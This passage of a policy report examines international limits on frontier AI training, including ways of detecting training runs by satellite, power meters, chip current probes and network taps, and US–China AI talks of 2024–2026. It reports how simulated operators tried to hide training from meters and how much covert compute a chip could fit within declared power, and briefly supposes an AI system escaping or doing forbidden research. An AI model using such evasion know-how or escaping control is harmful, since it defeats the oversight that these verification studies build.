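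Algorithmic progress might also slow under a ban. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of a supposed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, the known innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest appeared only at larger scales. For example, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that measured progress would have been far slower if training runs had not kept growing. A ban would stop that growth and limit the experiments researchers could run. The largest past advances took a great deal of computation to develop and validate, according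 to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

This is good news for the draft, but there is reason for doubt. Researchers have so far had little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs, because they could expect larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that under a lasting limit on computation, they might develop algorithms that make increasingly good use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

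The other reason is training data. Ho thinks better data may explain most of the recent gains, and some of that data comes from larger models. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the computation. The draft lets people keep using existing large models, so they could use them to write training material for small ones. It counts only the computation that adjusts a model's parameters, not the computation used to write the material. Inspectors would see the training data only for runs above 10²² FLOP.

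### Ability without a new large run

Users can also get more from a model by giving it more computation when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and on some benchmarks they were as big an improvement as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Teaching a model to reason takes further training, which the draft would cap at 10²³ FLOP, but the draft does not limit inference, so users could still run the model for longer.

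How far inference can replace training is uncertain. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a popular hypothesis that performance stays the same if a developer halves the computation used for one and doubles it for the other. If that held over a wide range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using a hundred times as much computation on each answer. Such answers would be expensive, and Barnett points out that anyone who needed that much inference might have to use a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

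But the inspectors would then have to find out what the inference was for. The draft makes this mostly unnecessary by requiring them only to tell training from inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was enough because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement has become harder to defend, because by October 2026 Tadepalli could cite AI companies' reports that their own models were speeding up their research. If models already in use can do AI research, people can use permitted inference to find better algorithms, which weaken the limit on training.

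Controlling inference would be much harder than controlling training. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The files of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy of a model is gone. MIRI's researchers conclude that a ban has to start before anyone trains a dangerous model. Test bans had no such deadline, because governments that already had large arsenals in 1963, 1974 and 1996 could still expect to benefit from limiting further tests.

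### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues suggest two responses to a weakening limit. The first is to keep lowering it. The technical body's director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

The ban works only while the chips needed for a dangerous run are easy to find. If the computation needed falls tenfold a year, a run that takes sixteen H100s today will take 0.16 of one in two years, running for the same length of time. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so a single home computer would then be enough. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, reaching that point would take about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong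 to do so.

Their second reply is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. The draft would ban or control work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training and on more efficient AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their plan but see no way to do without it, because a limit on computation alone would let progress continue through algorithms.

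No nuclear test ban prohibited research, and American and Soviet negotiators removed a research ban from the draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft AI agreement cites the American law of 1946 that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, but under that law one government controlled its own citizens. An international ban would require governments to convince each other that nobody in their countries was working on a forbidden idea.

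Research leaves much less to observe than a training run does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips, which is half of what the draft would leave unmonitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. Some ideas may need only a few people and ordinary computers.

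The other half of the innovations needed more. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the field eventually have to run larger tests, which monitors are more likely to notice. The number of people to watch is also manageable for now. Scher roughly estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. He lists 28 possible ways to check on them, including interviews, auditors inside companies, automatic code reviews, rewards for whistleblowers and sting operations. Several are familiar from police work or nuclear regulation, but some are not ready for use, and even a thorough interview programme would miss research done by AI systems. Anyone can copy such a system, and a small one can run on a home computer. But Scher says that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and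 moral objections than surveillance of people.

A research ban could slow progress without stopping it completely. Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. How much time this would buy depends on how closely progress follows effort. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of progress at a given level of technology is proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort and λ is at most 1, since researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Take the best estimate above, in which the hundredfold gap closes in two years:

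| Remaining research effort | If λ = 1 | If λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 20 years | 6 years |
| 1 per cent | 200 years | 20 years |

The true value of λ and Scher's guess about effort are both uncertain. The calculation also leaves out the tendency of ideas to become harder to find, which would lengthen these times, and the possibility that AI systems take over the forbidden research, which would shorten them. Still, it shows how much the draft depends on its limit on research, which is the part that is hardest to verify. The draft proposes a halt that could last for decades, but without that limit its thresholds might last for two years.

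### When the limits should end

The test-ban treaties did not need an end date or a condition for ending because nobody expected nuclear explosions to become safe. Most people who want to limit AI training do expect to lift the limits one day. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for doing so, including years of successful research on keeping AI under control, a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, and a single AI project under global supervision. Until then, their proposed treaty would have no end date. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. A government that wanted a real option to leave would have little reason to sign.

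*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) distinguishes between conditions for relaxing a limit, for example by raising the permitted number of FLOP, and conditions for ending the agreement. None of the treaties it surveys, from the naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, specifies what would complete its purpose. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member can leave.

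Finke thinks a good condition for lifting the limits should track the actual risk, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom and have a precedent. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might not accept its answer. If the condition were a long period without AI accidents, a country that wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. Safety under the limits is also weak evidence that AI would be safe without them.

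Finke therefore recommends a five-year limit. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it, much as the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to study the ozone layer before they agreed on cuts. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice, so that it could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to finish a large data centre.

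Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue until both the United States and China agree to lift them, so either country can keep them in place. Finke's plan expires after five years unless the parties agree to extend it, so a country that wants to resume large training runs can refuse an extension. This might make Finke's treaty easier to sign, but both sides could spend the five years preparing for its end.

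A fixed limit on FLOP could also become much less strict over five years. Finke assumes a limit on computation without a ban on research, and accepts that AI would keep improving under it. If the computation needed to reach a given capability kept falling tenfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the five years would achieve what takes 10²⁹ FLOP at the start, which is far more than anyone is known to have used. The parties would have to lower the limit every year to keep it as strict as it was when they signed.

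## Experiments in detecting AI training

To enforce a limit on large training runs, monitors have to find the data centres that could host them and then work out what the chips inside are doing. They can do much of the searching by satellite, without anyone's permission. To recognise training, they need instruments in or beside the building, and most published tests of such instruments date from 2026.

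### Finding data centres from above

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility that powerful usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

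Smaller sites blend in:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | About 7.6 months |

Satellites are much more useful for enforcing a high compute limit than a low one. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about three weeks. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list would set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. Reaching that would take the same site 63 years, and a site with 10,000 chips more than six years. These times assume, as before, that each chip averages half its full speed.

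Electricity records have the same weakness. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about as much power as a 100-chip site.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single experiment with an image classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but some larger ones may be hard to spot. Amazon's standard data centre, for example, has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that if a government tried to hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, others could not rule out its existence.

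Researchers using public sources have already found many of the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch had also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, though knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI now estimates that its catalogue covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage has not necessarily tripled, because the earlier figure is a share of chips rather than computing capacity.

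Searching for data centres is fairly simple. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana. At each site, they count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate the power supply and the number of chips. For a Google building in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Their first estimate for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 GW because they had misidentified the type of cooling.

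Epoch also uses permits and company statements, which are easiest to get in the United States. A government that wanted to keep a site secret would publish neither. Announcements can be misleading even for open projects, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found when it compared them with images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates. Still, outsiders can learn a good deal about a Chinese site. In November 2026, Epoch's researchers estimated that a Huawei facility in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

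None of this shows what the chips are computing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubt that satellites can even tell AI data centres from other kinds. Thermal images may show that a data centre is in use, because its temperature stays nearly constant all day, but the temperature would stay nearly constant whether the chips were training a model or answering questions.

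### The rhythm of a training run

When thousands of chips train a model together, each chip processes its share of the data, and then all of them exchange results before starting the next round. The chips draw about 30 per cent less power while exchanging results than while computing. A round takes about a second, so the power use of the whole facility rises and falls about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern, because requests arrive at different times and the system continually adds new ones to its workload and removes finished ones.

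Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data centre's power supply could pick up this rhythm. They simulated data centres in which one large workload took 90 per cent of the AI computing power and eight smaller training jobs shared the rest. A program then classified the large workload as training or inference from five minutes of meter readings.

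A perfectly steady rhythm would be easy to find. In practice, training slows down and speeds up as chips overheat or network links become congested. One standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 23 per cent of runs whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. The researchers therefore borrowed a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies in every frame. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong oscillations without jumping around. The score is

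V = (1/N) × max[ΣL − Σ|Δk|]

where N is the number of frames, L is the strength of the oscillation at each point on the path, on a logarithmic scale and relative to what is typical for that frame, and Δk is the number of frequency steps that the path moves between frames. The maximum is taken over all possible paths. Training scores high because a gently bending path can follow its rhythm. Inference also has strong oscillations now and then, but a path has to jump to reach them, and each jump lowers the score.

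The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 1 per cent of five-minute windows without a large training run would trigger it. At that setting, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from a single window, at every level of variation in rhythm tested. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full cycle would smooth out the rise and fall. When simulated operators tried to hide their training, the most successful went undetected in most five-minute windows, but the method detected at least 87 per cent of their runs within a day. Hiding also made training considerably more expensive.

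The main weakness is the data. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Companies do not share measurements of whole facilities, and the researchers have not yet tried the meter on a real data centre. The experts of 1958 also had little data and had to design a worldwide network from measurements of one underground explosion.

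### False alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a day has 288 five-minute windows, so an honest site would set off about 2.9 false alarms a day. If monitors put a meter on every data centre above 10 MW, they would get:

- 335 sites × 2.88 = about 960 false alarms a day
- 1,325 sites × 2.88 = about 3,800 false alarms a day.

If the windows are independent, about 94 per cent of honest sites would come under suspicion at least once a day, too many for any inspectorate to follow up.

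The solution is to judge the day's windows together. Kimpson and colleagues compare each window with 5,000 simulated windows from honest sites. If p is roughly the fraction of honest windows that score at least as high, the new window gets the value 1/(2√p). The program multiplies these values as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A median window, with p = 0.5, has a value of about 0.7, so the product tends to shrink at an honest site. A window that outscores all 5,000 has a value of about 35, so two in a row at the start of the day are enough to raise the alarm.

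This test should give a false alarm at an honest site on at most 0.1 per cent of days. In 2,000 simulated honest days it gave three, or 0.15 per cent, which is consistent with that limit. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, testing 335 to 1,325 sites once a day would produce 0.3 to 1.3 false alarms a day, or about 120 to 480 a year.

That is more than the 20 to 100 unidentified earthquakes a year that the experts of 1958 expected, but AI monitors who are unsure can keep measuring. A training run repeats its signal every second for days or months, whereas an underground explosion happens only once. With more measurements, a chance resemblance to training will usually disappear.

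More measurement does not help when legitimate work also follows a regular cycle, because it only makes monitors more confident in the wrong answer. Some ordinary scientific programs repeat the same calculation in a regular cycle, and inference on a large batch of stored documents may do so too. Kimpson and colleagues also found an oscillation caused by a chip's own power management. A site with a load like this could set off the alarm every day, so the estimate of one false alarm a day is optimistic. Monitors could keep a list of known look-alikes for each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments, but they would need access to the equipment to compile it.

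The number of sites is also uncertain, because the estimate of 335 to 1,325 covers data centres of every kind and probably misses some, especially in China. A treaty might require meters only at AI sites. At the 99 sites in one count of Epoch AI's catalogue, the same rates would give about 285 false alarms a day from separate windows, or one every ten days from the daily test.

### Measurements at the chip

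An instrument closer to the chip gets a much clearer signal. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip while it trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 kinds of non-AI work. A program that learned from some of these recordings could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in those recordings.

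The probe can do this even with a single chip, which doesn't have to synchronize with others, because training includes operations that inference lacks. In both, the model processes an input, but in training the chip then calculates how each weight should change and updates the weights. The speed of the update depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the current dips briefly.

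A monitor can also look for any departure from what the operator declared. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU doing permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program needed no examples of forbidden work. In the test, it detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, after a median of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

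At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips and a probe on each would have about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is far too few to establish a rate, and the chip was idle for most of those hours, so the real number could be very different. Monitors could also wait for alarms from many chips at once, since a large training run uses many. Kimpson tested one chip with a small model, so nobody knows how well that would work.

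An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the work is undeclared. The alarm stayed on almost continuously while the chip did harmless non-AI work that was not on the list. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The monitor also needs good recordings of permitted work. With recordings from a single session, it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors would need recordings from several sessions, much as the 1974 threshold treaty required calibration data. More worrying, with one set of badly chosen recordings the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so the fault could go unnoticed. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the monitor still detects it.

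### Counting operations

Treaty limits in FLOP require monitors to know how much computation took place as well as what kind. A power meter is a poor gauge of the amount because the energy used per operation varies so much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips ranging from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mainly on how precisely the chip represented numbers. One joule could therefore power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations.

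The paper estimates how much undeclared work a chip could do while its total energy use remained consistent with the declared work. Even if the monitor can confirm the number format of the declared work, the upper bound is 116 per cent of the chip's capacity. It can exceed 100 per cent because the chip performs more operations a second in simpler formats. This worst case combines several extremes, and perhaps no real workload could reach it. In a test, though, the researchers fitted in undeclared work equal to 41 per cent of capacity.

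If monitors could repeat the declared work on their own hardware and knew the clock speed of the operator's chips, the bound would fall to about 34 per cent. With further assumptions about the undeclared work and the chip's idle power, it would fall to 6 per cent. But monitors have no deployable way to verify the clock speed, and repeating the work without knowing it barely lowers the bound. For now, a power meter can provide evidence of training, but it cannot establish that a run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP.

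### Network taps

Monitors could instead check the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre's chips and the outside world. It would compute a hash, a short string that works like a fingerprint, for each piece of data that passes. The monitor would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

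Later the monitor could pick some hashes at random and demand the matching data. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, which would repeat the declared computation and check that it gives the same output, without showing the data to the monitor. If a fraction f of the records is false, a check of k random records finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. For f = 0.1 per cent, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding one, no matter how many records there are.

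Rival governments would have trouble agreeing on a processor they both trust, since either might suspect a hidden flaw. The design avoids this problem by using passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre. The operator could see everything the device sends to the monitor and confirm that it consists only of hashes.

A tap at the edge of a data centre would make it hard to send the results of a secret training run out through the cables, if inspectors also ruled out hidden cables and radios. It would not stop the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but not a working device, and they estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave to others the problem of repeating AI computations exactly, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different outputs on the same input.

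*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also considers taps on the connections between chips. The taps would give monitors much more direct evidence of what the chips are computing, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

### A declaration scheme and its secrets

Daley describes an agreement in which instruments like these could be useful. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, so that each government had warning of what the other was doing. Large runs would remain legal if they were declared and monitored. Daley thinks both governments might want such an agreement if neither expected a small lead to become permanent and both feared having to catch up in an emergency.

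National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrowly defined reports of chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data. If the evidence suggested a violation, the secretariat would ask for access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and how to respond, for example by tightening inspections or suspending access to each other's markets.

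Declarations would make the technical work easier. Kimpson's monitor, for instance, relies on a list of permitted work, and network taps are useful only if the operator has said what the data should be.

The reports would also give a rival more to study. Coe and Vaynman argued that inspections reveal military secrets along with evidence of compliance, and Daley adds that better analysis makes this worse. A program that can find a forbidden training run in a series of reports may also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are. It could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government would also have to consider what future AI systems might extract from data it had already handed over. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

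Experiments on chips give some support to this. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical emissions to recover the design and weights of neural networks. Weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and a treaty would require the company to let a rival's inspectors attach a related kind of sensor.

But monitors can sometimes use less revealing instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp's program did almost as well when they reduced the number of readings by a factor of 256. The simulated facility meter worked with two readings a second for an entire data centre. Such a meter would still show when large runs start and stop, but under Daley's scheme the operator would already have declared much of that. His argument therefore applies more strongly to detailed probes and network taps than to a slow meter on the main power supply. He suggests that independent teams test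 what each system leaks as well as what it detects. Researchers have so far measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks.

### Outside observation and consent

The claim that AI has no detection methods comparable to those for nuclear tests is still correct for observation from outside. A data centre releases nothing comparable to the debris from an atmospheric test. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides methods into those that need little or no access to the other country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware. Satellites are in the first group, but they can only find the buildings, and every instrument described above that can recognise training needs the observed country's approval. Large training runs cause power swings big enough to concern grid operators, but a foreign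 government has no meters on those grids.

Human sources can report a training run without their government's consent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work as the most readily available methods, because they need no new technology. Their reliability is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The defector who exposed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward about fifteen years after the ban on such weapons took effect.

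The claim is out of date where a government consents to monitoring. Researchers can recognise training on a real chip within seconds, and they have a plausible method for a whole data centre. A better comparison is with underground tests in 1958, when experts thought that identifying them depended on control posts in Soviet territory. AI monitors would have an easier task in one respect, because they would know where the declared chips were, whereas a country could set off an underground test almost anywhere.

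Because seismic waves cross borders, seismologists later learned to do from abroad much of the work they had expected to require posts inside the country being monitored. AI monitors cannot count on a similar improvement, so they would probably still need consent for access. They would also need that consent to measure how often their meter would raise a false alarm at an honest data centre, since the only false-alarm rates for a whole facility come from simulations.

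## The US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026

In 1958, governments appointed scientists to a conference in Geneva and asked them how to detect a nuclear test. Nothing similar has begun for AI. American and Chinese leaders and officials have discussed AI at several meetings since May 2024, but their official readouts include no instruction to work out how either country could detect a violation by the other. The readouts also contain very few commitments that either country could violate.

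| Meeting | Who took part | What they were there to do | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | American technical experts and Chinese foreign-policy experts | Discuss AI, though each side had a different subject in mind | None at the time |
| Lima, November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Hold a general summit | A statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi | Hold a summit with trade as a main subject | An agreement to start an AI dialogue |
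| New York, 20 September 2026 | Trade delegations under Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | Negotiate on trade and hold a first exchange on AI | Specific questions left for November |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Hold a state visit | An AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Meet during an Asia-Pacific summit | By the American account, an understanding on humans in military decisions |

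### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Geneva meeting failed because the delegations had come to discuss different things. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans wanted a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks of AI, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Ryan Hass, who once worked on China policy in the White House, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a recorded conversation. He thinks diplomats should have agreed on an agenda and on what to expect before the meeting. The delegates of 1958 also argued about their agenda for days, but Eisenhower and Khrushchev had already exchanged letters about what the scientists would study.

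In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, attributes this statement to the Geneva meeting. That may be right, but the statement required no technical work, and the two governments gave up little by making it, since neither had said it wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The statement did not define human control or provide a way to check it.

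Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the promise to other nuclear powers and add operational detail. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are acceptable. A monitor would then have to determine whether an AI system running on some of either country's most secret computers sorts radar data or recommends a launch.

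### The agreements of May and September 2026

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. When Trump visited Beijing that May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and poultry among the results but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent, however, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements.

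Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors, which include terrorists and criminal gangs. Such an agreement would be quite unlike a test ban, because each government would police other people without having to prove anything about its own programme. It would still affect the two countries differently. Chinese companies let people download many of their models for free, and the Trump administration reportedly considered acting against such models until American technology companies objected, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank.

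The September talks in New York were part of a round of trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, and mentions AI only in its last sentence. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Center for American Progress notes that Reuters had reported before the talks that the Americans wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. They had also suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. This would help catch attackers, but it would not show either government whether the other was keeping a promise.

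A few days later, the two governments each published a list of results from the Washington summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) both state that the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and that the two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents. The lists differ on small points, such as whether the next exchange was to take place "by November" (the American text) or "in November" (the Chinese text). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls it AI throughout.

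Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963 while they were still deadlocked over inspections. The hotline needed no verification because it did not require either side to give anything up. An incident channel can start without verification for the same reason.

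Stricter rules for the channel might bring verification into the talks. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from an account run by China's state broadcaster, describes three subjects for the November dialogue. The first is what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control. The second is incident reporting, including which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it doesn't. The third is a wider framework that would include more countries. The article also quotes someone close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that the September talks had too little time for specific issues.

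A duty to report incidents would at least be something a country could break. To detect a breach, the other country would need its own evidence that an incident had happened. It might get this from a victim's computer records if an AI system had broken into a foreign network, but probably not if the system had escaped and stayed within its home country.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week later, the two governments had still not said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert,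 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting differs from the American one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, but Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had reached an agreement about them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement from that interview. In one, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, nobody may launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

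The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Both would be hard to check because other countries can see a missile launch but not whether an officer or a computer ordered it. An officer who approved every computer recommendation within a second would arguably satisfy both. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

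It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place separately from the summit. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri published on 24 November, still describes the round as planned for that month. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

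If specialists from the two countries compare their methods for testing models, it will be the first official technical work of this kind. Singer, who compares such tests to crash tests for cars, points out that the methods are immature and mostly unstandardised, and that models change after release. The specialists would be testing their own countries' models for danger, not checking the other country's compliance. But any later limit on what models can do would need an agreed test, so the work could help with verification.

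### What the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue contributes

For seven years, the American think tank Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says in *From Geneva* that it lets people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". He says officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. He hopes unofficial participants contribute better ideas, but does not claim that they have more access than officials. Brookings says the dialogue has explored issues before governments had fully developed their positions.

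Hass and Edelman say that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust, and that progress comes in jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. Edelman was struck to hear people in Beijing say that AI was moving faster than their government could keep up with. He and his colleagues have also heard Chinese participants worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

In that conversation, neither man credits the dialogue with a particular agreement or describes any work on detecting violations. The influence of the Pugwash scientists of 1962 is easier to trace because they signed a proposal for sealed seismic stations. The dialogue may have had a similar influence in 2026. In May, Xiao Qian, who represents Tsinghua in the dialogue, recommended technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents.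 Four months later their governments agreed on an incident channel. But Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had recommended something similar, also in May, as had the Center for American Progress before the Washington summit. Bessent also pressed for the channel, so its origin is hard to establish.

### Leaders, laggards and companies

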